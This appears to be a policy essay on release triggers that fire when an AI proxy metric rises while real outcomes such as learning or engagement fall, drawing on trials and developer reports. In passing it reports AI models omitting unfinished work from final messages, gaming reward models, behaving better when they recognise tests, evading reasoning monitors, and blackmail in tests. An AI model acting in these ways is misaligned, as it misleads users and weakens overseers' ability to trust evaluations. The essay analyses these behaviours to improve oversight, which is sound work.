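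Averaging all the alignment tests would probably not have triggered a report. Measuring the rate of disclosing obstacles separately would have shown a rise, and a report would have been due if that rise exceeded d.

The separate rate is the better choice here, because someone who hands over a long task relies on the final message to learn what remains undone. Suppose an agent has to total a year of invoices, cannot open the file for March, and delivers a tidy spreadsheet without mentioning the missing month. Eleven months are correct, so the work might still earn a high mark, but the user has a wrong total and no reason to doubt it. A more capable model can make this worse, since people check polished work less.

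One possible excuse for the omissions is brevity. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* notes that the model is more concise by default than earlier ones, and a shorter message has less room for caveats. Nobody has shown that brevity was the cause, but OpenAI could test this by asking both models for messages of the same length. If brevity were the cause, the fault would be easier to fix, but the user would still have lacked the information.

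OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. That helps people who use Codex, but not necessarily the customers of a business that builds its own product on the model. The report should therefore give the omission rate with and without the instructions.

These points favour counting the omissions as a reportable divergence, provided the rise exceeded a threshold set beforehand. Whether OpenAI should have blocked the launch would still depend on how often the omissions happened and how serious they were. OpenAI disclosed the problem without a trigger, so a trigger would have made more difference at a company less willing to disclose. A published threshold would also help outsiders understand why GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's bar for honest reporting and GPT-6.2 Astra passed.

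### The developer writes the standard

A company that has to report breaches of its own rules has a reason to write rules that are easy to follow. OpenAI usually aims the Spec no more than about three months ahead of what its models already do. In Guo and Wolfe's test, the judge was also an OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, which gave itself the highest score. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approved of the cancellation but argued that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous model reaches the public.

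Still, a company's own standard works as a minimum, since the company has little ground to object to its own promises. The documents are public, so others can do the scoring, as Ahmed and colleagues did. They found that the average score from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judges was close to the score from each developer's own judge, so bias in the judge may be a smaller problem than weak rules. A regulator could address weak rules by requiring a few common clauses, such as one on telling users about unfinished work, and leaving the rest to each company.

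An auditor cannot test every promise from a model's answers. In the Spec, for example, OpenAI promises to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. An auditor would have to inspect the reward signals to check this.

### Good behaviour is not a good result

A tutor can be honest, polite and accurate while the student learns nothing. Health advice can satisfy every clause of a written standard and still leave a patient worse off if the patient misunderstands it. Neither failure would show up in a compliance rate, and the CPR example shows that greater compliance can even go with less benefit.

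How well a written standard of behaviour can stand in for the outcome depends on the clause. When a model conceals unfinished work, the concealment is most of the harm, because the user loses information they need to act. Flattery is less closely tied to the harm it may cause, but the GPT-4o case showed that its rate is still worth tracking. A model's behaviour is too loosely linked to learning or recovery from illness to stand in for either outcome. A behaviour standard is most useful where the harm happens within the conversation or the task.

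A behaviour rate can also become a proxy once developers train on it. Anthropic found that training Claude on prompts very similar to a test for blackmail greatly reduced blackmail on that test but did not improve its results on a separate alignment assessment kept out of training. Training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving admirably carried over to other situations. The scenarios used for a trigger therefore have to stay out of training.

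### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, according to the OpenAI system card quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without saying so. A low violation rate is less reassuring when a model recognises the test, although recognition does not prove that the model acts differently.

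A comparison between releases does not cancel the problem if recognition is increasing. Let a be the share of tests that a model recognises. Then:

measured rate = a × rate when it recognises a test + (1 − a) × rate when it does not

Suppose the old release recognises half the tests and breaks a rule in 2% of those and 10% of the rest, giving a measured rate of 6%. The new release recognises 90% of tests and breaks the rule in 2% of those and 20% of the rest, giving a measured rate of 3.8%. The trigger would record an improvement, although the model now breaks the rule twice as often when it does not identify a situation as a test. Mowshowitz draws a similar lesson from GPT-6.2 Astra's level scores and expects evaluations to become more misleading over time.

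Developers can try to measure a by reading the model's written reasoning, but this method is becoming less dependable. OpenAI reports in the GPT-6 Astra system card that models of this class could evade monitors of their reasoning when told to.

One response is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic revised its audit scenarios to use specific and varied names and places, remove wording that implied nobody was watching, and make opportunities for bad behaviour subtler and place them later in the conversation. Another approach is to start from real use. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took users' conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the final answer and automatically labelled the results. Such prompts give a model fewer clues that it is being tested and, unlike Guo and Wolfe's prompts, reflect how often people make each kind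 of request.

This method suits chat better than long tasks. The old model wrote the earlier answers in each conversation, so a habit the new model would develop over several turns may not appear. For an agent, the developer would also have to recreate the files, websites and tools the original user had, and differences in that copy could change the result or reveal to the model that it is being tested. OpenAI describes the estimates as imperfect, partly because the traffic changes over time. Outsiders cannot repeat the estimates without access to private conversations, so a regulator that relied on such rates would need an auditor inside the company.

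## Can each deployment name its own proxy and outcome?

Whether a student learns or a patient recovers usually becomes clear only after the conversation ends. The school or clinic that uses a model is more likely to find out than the company that trained it, which is a reason to attach the trigger to each deployment. Before using a model, the deployer would declare what it selects for when choosing or adjusting it, what result it wants, how long that result takes to appear, and how large a gap it must report. A tutoring company might declare that it selects for finished lessons and wants better exam marks at the end of term. It would then have to report any update that raised the number of finished lessons but lowered marks by more than 2%.

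This scheme is an analytical proposal, but some deployers already measure both a proxy and an outcome. Meta has come close to a working trigger.

### Meta's AI characters

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built 15 versions of the model behind these characters, starting from its open model Llama 3.1. Meta launched the product publicly in July 2024 and deployed eight more versions by April 2025.

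The stated goal was to increase engagement. Engagement can only be measured once people use a model, so training could not optimise it directly. Meta instead trained reward models as a proxy. The main one was a preference model, trained on annotators' choices of the more engaging reply in each pair. Others predicted what users would do next, such as send another message within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Meta combined the scores into a composite reward.

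It then ran a seven-day A/B test of each new version, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the current one. It used two measures:

breadth = average share of the test period's days on which a user engaged

depth = average amount of engagement per user who engaged at all

Seven of the eight versions deployed after the launch improved both. Version 14, for instance, raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

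Version 12 was the exception. Before each launch, Meta uses a reward model to compare the new version's replies with its predecessor's. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the new version wins. On prompts from real users, version 12 had a win rate of 70.7%, whereas successful versions stayed between 50% and 65%. On prompts from internal testers, its win rate was only 43.7%. In the A/B test, breadth rose by just 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that version 12 had learned to score well with the reward model on the kind of traffic used to train that model, without becoming more engaging.

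This is a divergence if the proxy is the win rate on user traffic and the outcome is depth. With d set at 1%, Meta would have had to report it if the confidence interval for depth lay entirely below −1%. A trigger based on breadth would not have fired.

Depth can fall even when nobody spends less time, because it is an average over only the people who engage. Suppose 100 people spend ten minutes each with a character, and ten more join after a new version and spend five minutes each. If the first 100 still spend ten minutes each, depth falls by 4.5% while total time rises by 5%. Breadth hardly changed in version 12, so newcomers probably do not explain the fall in depth.

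Meta responded by capping the win rate at 65%, with a target of 60%, and by treating a wide gap between the two win rates as a warning. The next three versions stayed under the cap, and engagement rose again. A cap can stop a version without first exposing users to it in a week-long A/B test.

Still, the 65% figure comes from a single failure, and its meaning may change. One of Meta's reward models, trained on data up to late September 2024, agreed with annotators on 61% of live-chat comparisons in its newest batch of data. On the October batch, agreement was only 50%, no better than guessing. Meta keeps retraining its reward models on new data, but a 65% win rate is much weaker evidence if the reward model is out of date.

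Meta also found two reasons why its predictions of user behaviour made poor training rewards. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and friendly goodbyes are common, so a model could raise its score by flattering. They also tended to reward a final answer but not the clarifying question that made it possible, so the scores favoured long answers over questions. Meta therefore kept these scores out of reinforcement learning and used them only to help choose which replies a new version should imitate.

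All of these precautions protect Meta's product metric. The outcome was engagement, so a version that made lonely people more dependent on a character would have counted as a success if they chatted more. Nie and colleagues track features of the replies, such as preachiness and needless refusals, and describe screening for safety violations, but they report no outcome such as loneliness or sleep. OpenAI's study found a link between heavy use of ChatGPT and poor well-being. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to treat engagement as a benefit.

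If deployers can declare any outcome, many will choose one like Meta's, a figure they already collect and want to raise. A useful declaration would need to include at least one outcome that can get worse while the company's own figures improve.

### Outcomes outside the product

A trial of a diet chatbot shows what such a comparison can involve. Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Can't Help*, followed 81 people for seven weeks in May and June 2024. Everyone kept a food diary in an app, and the researchers assigned each person at random to one of three versions of the chatbot:

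- The basic version sent summaries of the diary written from fixed templates.
- The reworded version used Llama 3 8B, a small language model, to vary the wording of those messages.
- The full version added a fine-tuned model that offered support with problems such as eating under stress.

The researchers measured how far people were from their calorie and nutrient goals, how they felt according to a weekly questionnaire, and how often they used the chatbot.

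The rewording had looked promising in a quick test, where 20 crowd workers preferred the reworded messages about 65% of the time. In the trial, use rose from 4.9 days in the first week to 5.1 in the last among people with the full version, and fell from 5.3 to 4.4 among those with the basic version. But neither diet nor mood showed a consistent gain.

Even the difference in use is uncertain. The researchers made 33 comparisons between pairs of groups across diet, mood and engagement, and two were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. The chatbot also offered its advice feature to the full-version group every Friday, and all participants earned vouchers for taking part, so their use is weak evidence of how much they valued it.

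A divergence trigger would not have fired here, because no outcome clearly got worse. Yet a health service that had paid for the advice feature would want to know if it had bought more use and no better diets. A declaration could therefore include a promised gain, g, and a further rule:

report if ΔP > 0 and the data rule out a gain of g in the outcome

This trial was too small to apply such a rule with much confidence. With fewer than 30 people in each group, it could have missed a useful benefit. A larger model might also have given better advice. Funding determined the trial's seven-week length, which may have been too short. Measuring the outcome also required participants to log their meals every day, which few customers of an ordinary app would do for long.

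Software companies can measure outcomes more easily, because the code stays in their own records. A coding agent's proxy might be the tests it passes or the score an automated evaluator gives its work. The company can later check whether it had to undo the agent's change or repair a fault.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes software that makes this comparison. It checks whether code changes a company has accepted survive for 30 days, and calculates how well the evaluator's earlier scores correlate with survival. If the correlation falls below a set threshold, the software marks the evaluator as broken and blocks publication of the headline results. Jarmak counts a rising proxy as an incident if its link to independent quality is weakening, even if no score has crossed a limit. The check exists in code but has never run on live data, so nobody knows whether the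 threshold is a good one.

Watching the correlation could give an earlier warning than waiting for the outcome to fall, but it could also raise false alarms. Survival is known only for accepted changes. If a team starts accepting only changes that score above 90, the remaining scores lie close together, and the correlation will tend to fall even if the evaluator is as good as before. Lost records or a shift in the kind of work can have the same effect. Jarmak advises finding the cause before changing the acceptance threshold, because raising it selects more strongly on a score that may no longer mean much. Survival is also an imperfect measure, because a bad change can easily last 30 days if nobody runs the code.

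A software company could also compare two agents directly by assigning each task to one of them at random and counting how many of each agent's changes it later undoes. This is simpler than assigning people, because the same engineer can receive work from both.

The table shows what each deployment could put in a declaration. The promised gain is a suggestion for analysis, and the other entries follow the sources.

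| Item | Meta's characters | Diet chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Reward-model win rate | Days of use | Evaluator's scores |
| Outcome | Breadth and depth of engagement | Distance from diet goals, and mood | Accepted changes that survive |
| Delay | 7 days | 7 weeks | 30 days |
| Gap that requires action | Win rate above 65%; no limit set for the outcome | No sign of the promised gain | Correlation below a set threshold |

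### Keeping a holdout on an old model

A holdout has to last at least as long as the outcome takes to appear. A social media company can freeze its own algorithm for that long, but a deployer that rents a language model can keep the old version only while the provider still serves it. If the outcome takes 12 months to appear, the provider has to promise to serve the old version for 12 months. Someone also has to pay for the extra computing capacity and for engineers to keep both versions working with the rest of the product.

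The deployer must then decide what to freeze. The model's instructions, search tools and safety filters all affect its answers, and each may change several times a year. Sigerson and colleagues point out that companies often keep updating the new version during a long experiment. A holdout can therefore show that a product has got worse, but not which update was responsible. Separate holdouts for the largest updates would help, but each group would be smaller.

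Users also adapt, which can make a better model look worse. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which people ask a model to draft emails, and success is measured by whether they copy the draft. Everyone starts with a routine email. Those who receive an excellent draft then ask for a difficult email, those who receive a merely usable draft ask for another routine email, and the rest stop.

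| | Routine: usable drafts | Routine: excellent drafts | Difficult: usable drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 10% | 30% |
| New model | 90% | 80% | 70% |

Excellent drafts also count as usable. With 100 users on each model, both models succeed 90% of the time in the first round. In the second round, the old model receives 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones and succeeds 83.3% of the time. The new model receives 10 routine requests and 80 difficult ones and succeeds 72.2% of the time. The new model is at least as good at both kinds of email, but it would score 11.1 points lower in an A/B test, and a trigger based on copied drafts could fire.

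Li splits such a difference into two parts:

difference = change in success on the old mix of requests + effect of the new mix of requests

On the old mix, the new model is 4.4 points better. The harder mix lowers its success rate by 15.6 points, which leaves it 11.1 points behind after rounding. A deployer that measures success per request should report both changes. Doing so also helps detect the opposite problem, where a model raises its success rate by steering people towards easy tasks. Outcomes measured per person, such as exam marks, avoid much of this difficulty, because a student who attempts harder work and learns more will do better in the exam.

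Habits can also hide changes. People who learned that the old model wrote difficult emails badly may not ask the new one to write them, so an early test would miss the improvement. It could also miss harm in uses people have not yet tried, such as legal advice. Analysts often discard the first days of an experiment to let people settle into a new product. Li warns that this gives more weight to the later days, when the two groups may be making very different requests.

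A deployer also can't stop its holdout group from using other models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, which offers models from many companies, describes customers trying each new leading model and finds that some who left a model later came back. If people in the holdout group get similar answers from a competitor's new model, the difference between the groups shrinks. Suppose an update lowers an outcome by 1.3%, and 30% of the holdout group suffers the same decline from using a similar model elsewhere. The measured fall is then 0.7 × 1.3%, or 0.91%, which is too small to reach a 1% threshold. Asking people which other models they use would help a deployer judge how far to trust a small difference.

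A 12-month holdout raises an ethical problem because, if the new version gives more accurate health advice, some people get worse advice for a year. But nobody knows for certain at the start which version is better, and a holdout protects its members from a bad update. Anyone left on the previous GPT-4o in April 2025, for example, would have avoided the more flattering version. Medical researchers handle the same problem by setting rules in advance for ending a trial once the evidence is clear. A deployer could do the same and tell people that they may be using an older version. It could also give urgent safety fixes to both groups, though the holdout would then no longer measure the effect of those fixes.

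If a full year still seems too long, the deployer could give groups the update in random order over several months. Everyone would receive it eventually, but the comparison would end when the last group switched, so slower effects would go unnoticed.

### Could simulated users replace the wait?

Language models can also simulate the users, which would give a result in hours without withholding anything from real users. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) sets out two conditions that such a test must meet to give the right answer for real people. The simulated response must capture everything about the change that affects the real response, and the relationship between simulated and real responses must stay the same in the new experiment.

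The researchers, who work at Spotify, tried the method on old headline experiments from the website Upworthy. They chose 417 in which only one of the two headlines was a question. Among real visitors, the question headlines lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini predicted each headline's click rate ten times, and its predictions implied a fall of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. If d had been 0.1 points, only the real fall would have exceeded it.

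Persson and colleagues then used real click rates to correct the predictions. Their two most flexible methods estimated falls of 0.079 and 0.072 points, close enough to the human result that chance could explain the difference. Both estimates are still only about two-thirds of the human result, so the correction may not have removed all of the error.

The correction also depends on real results from similar changes, so simulation works least well for new kinds of change, where a quick answer would be most useful. Persson and colleagues recommend a small human pilot in such cases, and a larger one if a wrong decision would have worse consequences. For outcomes that take months, the deployer has to infer the real short-run reaction from a simulated one, and then infer the long-run result from that. Long conversations add another source of error. Li notes that a small difference between a simulated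 user and a real one can grow with each turn.

Simulated users cannot provide some outcomes. A simulated student can answer as if it understood a lesson, but it will have no exam result next term, and a simulated patient has no blood pressure to measure. Simulated users can help a deployer find obvious faults before launch and decide which updates need a long holdout, but a declared outcome should come from people or from records of what happened to them.

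### Who holds which data?

Meta could compare a reward model's preferences with people's behaviour because it both trained the model and ran the product. In most deployments, this information is split between two companies, and some of it is held by neither. The table shows the usual arrangement, though contracts vary.

| Information | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signals, their weights and training logs | Yes | No |
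| Dates and contents of model updates | Yes | Only what the provider announces |
| The deployer's own instructions and tools | Sometimes | Yes |
| Conversations | Sometimes, depending on the contract | Usually |
| Results such as marks or undone code | Rarely | Often |
| Results that appear after a customer leaves | Rarely | Rarely |

A tutoring company might find that its students' marks fell in March without knowing that in February the provider had changed how it rewards short answers. The provider wouldn't know that the marks had fallen. To connect the drop to the change, the provider would need to give every version a lasting label, announce each change and keep the previous version available. The tutoring company could then compare the two versions and report the difference in marks to the provider without sharing any student's conversations.

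The provider could also compare results across customers. One tutoring company's poor term may be due to a new textbook or a weak group of students. If marks fall at 20 companies after the same update, but only among students using the new version, the model is the likely cause.

Small deployers may see little of either the proxy or the outcome. A tutoring company with 200 students has too few for a reliable comparison, may never learn their exam results, and cannot see how the model was trained. Monitoring can fill part of this gap. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes a small detector that screens an agent's work for reward hacking and costs very little to run, although it relies heavily on the agent's visible reasoning. Such a detector can catch a coding agent that cheats on its tests, but it cannot measure whether the tutoring company's students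 learned anything.

### Should the duty fall on deployers?

The best argument for placing the duty on deployers is that they know what the model is for. A hospital can choose readmissions as its outcome and a software company can choose reverted code changes, so no single measure has to suit both. Deployers can also act on what they find by changing their instructions, returning to an older version or switching provider. Many already collect the relevant results for other reasons.

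But a deployer that chooses what it will later have to report can choose something easy. Its interests may differ from those of the people affected, as when an employer cares about how quickly staff answer customers and the customers care about whether the answers are right. A duty to report bad results can also discourage a company from looking for them. Requiring deployers to declare an outcome before launch, and to publish it whether or not it changes, would limit this problem. In Jarmak's approach to automated code review, the author of a proposed change cannot alter the rules used to judge it. Similarly, a deployer could give control of the outcome and threshold to someone outside the team that launches updates.

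A declaration also requires the deployment to have a definite purpose, which a general assistant such as ChatGPT lacks. OpenAI is both the provider and the deployer of ChatGPT, so giving the duty to the deployer does not settle which outcome to choose.

Deployer triggers therefore make most sense for large deployments with one main purpose and results that somebody already records. The deployer would name the outcome and measure it, while the provider would keep old versions available and explain what had changed. A provider that runs its own general assistant would do both. Asking every small business to run a holdout would create a lot of paperwork for very little evidence. A tutoring company with 200 students could instead pool its exam results with those of other tutoring companies that use the same model, provided they could agree on what to measure.

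## Can one outcome serve a whole domain of use?

Tutoring companies could pool their exam results because they have similar aims for their students. A regulator could extend this idea by grouping uses with a shared aim into domains and choosing one outcome for each. The developer of a general-purpose model would then measure these outcomes for every major release. In education, the measurement would include students who use the model through a tutoring company, a school or ChatGPT. This hypothetical scheme would cover general assistants and small deployers, where triggers tied to single deployments work badly.

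A developer could score a sample of real conversations in each domain, which is quick but captures only what people type. Or it could run a new trial for each release, randomly assigning volunteers to the new or old version and following them until the result appears.

### The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

The fullest example of scoring real conversations comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, who analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, judgments or actions:

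- Reality distortion potential arises when Claude confirms a doubtful belief, for example that a neighbour is spying on the user through the television.
- Value judgment distortion potential arises when a user hands moral judgments to Claude, such as whether a partner is "toxic".
- Action distortion potential arises when a user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages that Claude has written word for word.

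To protect privacy, no researcher read the conversations in this sample. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those that had little to do with the question, such as technical work, leaving 110,233 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one from "none" to "severe" on all three kinds of distortion and on four risk factors, such as emotional attachment to the AI. Finally, the researchers used a tool called Clio to group descriptions of similar conversations and summarise each group.

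To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 other conversations, which users had sent to Anthropic as feedback. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The researchers also ran both models on 5,000 feedback conversations. The first filter would have dropped about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on any scale.

Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

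| Potential for | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe rates are so low that a small error rate in the classifier could account for them. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of the 110,233 filtered conversations as severe, those errors would make up 0.07% of the whole sample, almost as much as the 0.076% it found for reality distortion. Fifty labelled conversations are too few to rule out an error rate that small, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

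The differences between domains are large enough to be more dependable. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did roughly 5% of those on health and roughly 5% of those on society and culture. (All three figures are slightly higher in Anthropic's summary.) The rate was close to zero for software development, which made up about 40% of use, so an average over all use would be a poor measure of the personal domains.

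### Approval before and after people act

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. The pattern held in every domain, so kinder ratings of personal conversations do not fully explain it. A developer that trained on these ratings could raise both approval and disempowerment potential.

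For actions and value judgments, however, approval fell well below the baseline when the text suggested that the potential had become real, for instance because a user had sent a message that Claude drafted. Some of that drop comes from the method, since the classifier treated expressions of regret as a sign of real distortion, and people who regret something seldom praise it. The result for value judgments is especially weak because the researchers never found a confirmed example to check that classifier against.

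People who appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in some cases to have ended a relationship or confronted someone because of it, still approved of the conversation at a rate above the baseline. Asking users again later would therefore miss some of the worst cases.

All of these findings concern potential harm visible in text. The researchers could not follow anyone after the conversation ended, and a person who sent Claude's message unchanged may have been happy with it. Signs of actual distortion appeared in only 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. Sharma and colleagues consider these lower bounds, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. The sample also mixed several Claude models without assigning them at random, so it cannot show whether one release was worse than another. Rates like these can help a regulator decide which domains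 to study, but they cannot serve as the outcome.

### Practice scores and exams

In education, researchers have measured the outcome itself. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. According to PsyPost, the trial took place in about 50 classrooms in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute maths sessions. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, another used GPT Tutor, which had instructions designed to protect learning, and a third had no AI.

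Practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than without AI. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. Students who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this loss. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students with AI were too optimistic about how much they were learning, so they could not be relied on to notice the problem.

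If practice grades were the proxy and unaided grades the outcome, a trigger that compared GPT Base with no AI would have fired at any threshold well below 17%. Switching from GPT Base to GPT Tutor would have improved both measures. Both tutors ran on GPT-4, so the difference came from their design, and a single result for the model cannot cover every tutoring product built on it. A domain trial could at least test the ordinary assistant and one version with common tutoring instructions.

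*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) found a similar divergence over a much longer period. The study followed 26,811 students in a Chinese county for up to 30 months and compared those who started using AI with those who never did. Within six months, homework scores rose by 18% and homework took 30% less time, but marks in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%. College entrance exam marks fell by 18% and high school entrance exam marks by 24%, though the full loss took about two years to appear.

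The losses were concentrated among users who finished homework faster than the quickest students without AI, which suggests that AI was doing the work. Users who spent the normal amount of time had similar exam marks to non-users. According to PPC Land's account of the paper, a fall this large in any one subject occurs in about 4% of monthly results even among students without AI, so a teacher who sees only that subject could think it ordinary and miss the problem.

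Students in this study chose when to start using AI and reported the date themselves, so some may have turned to it because they were already losing interest in school. Exam marks had followed nearly the same path in both groups beforehand, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, 2026) provides separate evidence that students outsource their work. It used records from ALEKS, an online learning system, to compare word problems, which are easy to give to a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are harder to give to one. College students' time on the word problems fell by 26.9% over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release.

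AI can also improve learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI did better on an unaided test immediately afterwards and, by a smaller margin, a week later. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. A new release could therefore help or harm learning depending on which habit it encourages, and practice scores alone would not show which.

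### Believed and measured speed in software

Experienced programmers can misjudge the effect of AI on their own work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 of them for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The programmers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. Listing the tasks first prevented AI from making people look productive merely by splitting the work into more pieces. The researchers then estimated:

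change in time = average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden − 1

The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards believed there had been a 20% reduction. AI had actually increased their time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

That slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning group (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new one (from 15% less to 9% more). METR believes the true saving was probably larger, because some people declined to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people who ran several agents at once struggled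 to report their time. METR calls the results very weak evidence about the size of the gain and is redesigning the study.

A divergence trigger would avoid part of this difficulty because it compares two releases. Participants would have to accept the previous model for some tasks, but they would never have to work without AI.

Beliefs about speed remain a poor outcome even if AI now saves time. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much the value of their work increased ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One likely reason is that people take on minor tasks because they take little effort with AI. People can also underestimate their gain in speed. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant,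 in which people finished a small assigned task 56% faster but estimated a gain of about 35%.

Measured time can also be too narrow if it leaves out work that falls on colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster. The data are not experimental, so AI may not be the only cause, but they suggest that a programming trigger should count colleagues' time spent on review and repairs, with reported speed as the proxy.

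### A complete trigger for tutoring

The education studies give enough detail to design a trigger for a new release. The choices below are a worked proposal that no developer or regulator has adopted.

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Proxy | Marks on practice questions that students answer with the assistant |
| Outcome | Marks in a supervised exam without AI |
| Delay | Six months, with a second reading after two years |
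| Comparison group | Classes chosen at random to keep the previous release |
| Threshold | A fall of more than 0.05 standard deviations, with 95% confidence |

The exam has to come from outside the company, and its questions have to stay out of training. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which students helped by LearnLM, an AI tutor, were as good at correcting their mistakes as students with human tutors alone. The trial could measure only immediate learning. To measure lasting effects, the paper also recommends external standardised tests, along with giving each student one kind of support throughout and following them for several months.

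In the Chinese study, the losses in monthly exams took six months to develop. By then the developer may have released another model, so the result would often come too late to delay a launch. It could still lead the developer to correct the fault or restore the old behaviour. A test after one week would give an earlier warning, but it could miss losses that build slowly.

Every student in a class should receive the same release, because classmates share answers and a teacher may change the homework for everyone. Assigning releases by class makes the trial larger. A standard deviation measures how widely marks are spread, and a fall of 0.05 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the range to about the 48th percentile. Suppose the true fall is 0.15 standard deviations, earlier marks predict half of the variation between students, and a tenth of the remaining variation is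 between classes. To have an 80% chance of requiring a report, the trial would need about 107 classes of 25 students on each release, or some 5,350 students in all.

The developer would have to report if practice marks rose and the confidence interval for the fall in exam marks lay wholly above 0.05 (for example, from 0.08 to 0.22). But the trigger would not fire if both releases harmed learning equally. Bastani and colleagues found the harm from GPT Base by comparing it with no AI at all. A third group without the assistant would reveal such harm, but it would be hard to maintain for six months when most students have AI on their phones. In the Chinese county, about 80% of students reported using AI by June 2025.

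### Where does a domain begin and end?

A nursing student who asks about a drug dose may be revising for an exam or about to treat a patient. These uses have different outcomes, but existing categories often group conversations by topic instead of aim. One of the eleven categories in the Claude study, "education and career", could include both algebra homework and job applications, and no single exam could cover both. The categories also overlap, since software development accounts for about 40% of conversations, education and career for 38%, and business and finance for 26%, which add up to more than 100%.

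Trials avoid much of this problem, because researchers can recruit students and mark their exams without labelling any conversations. For scored samples, the developer could count a conversation in every domain it covers and use the same sorting method for both releases. Otherwise the developer could improve a domain's figures by moving difficult conversations into another domain.

Sorting also helps separate a change in the model from a change in what people ask. In Claude's feedback data, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The riskiest domains grew over that period, which alone would raise the overall rate. But the rate also rose within those domains, so the changing mix cannot fully explain the increase. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause, which may have been the models, the users or a change in who gives feedback.

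Some uses, such as writing a funeral speech or inventing a board game, will fit no domain. Others, such as running a team of agents, may be too new to have one. The developer could put all of these in a residual group and check the model's behaviour there against the developer's written standard. If one kind of use in the group grew large or attracted many complaints, a regulator could make it a separate domain.

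### Outcomes on which people disagree

Companionship is a recognisable domain, but people disagree about what a good result would be. A regulator could measure loneliness, time spent with friends or satisfaction with the AI companion, and a new release might improve one while worsening another. Someone who has chosen an AI partner may not regard less time with friends as a loss. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, one on relationships with AI and one on personal advice. Neither found clear long-term benefits to well-being. Even when such trials measure several effects, someone still has to decide which ones should count.

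Political advice is even harder to judge by one outcome, because a voter who changes party after talking to an assistant may have learned something or been misled. A trial could test whether voters know facts that rival parties accept, such as what a proposed law would change, but it could not determine whether a voter ought to give more weight to liberty or equality.

Researchers can avoid imposing their own values by judging each result by the person's values. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment this way, but a chat rarely shows what someone's values are. In a trial, researchers could ask people at the start what they hope to gain, then ask months later whether they regret following the advice. In the feedback data, people who had adopted false beliefs still approved of the conversations, so researchers would need to check facts as well as ask about regret.

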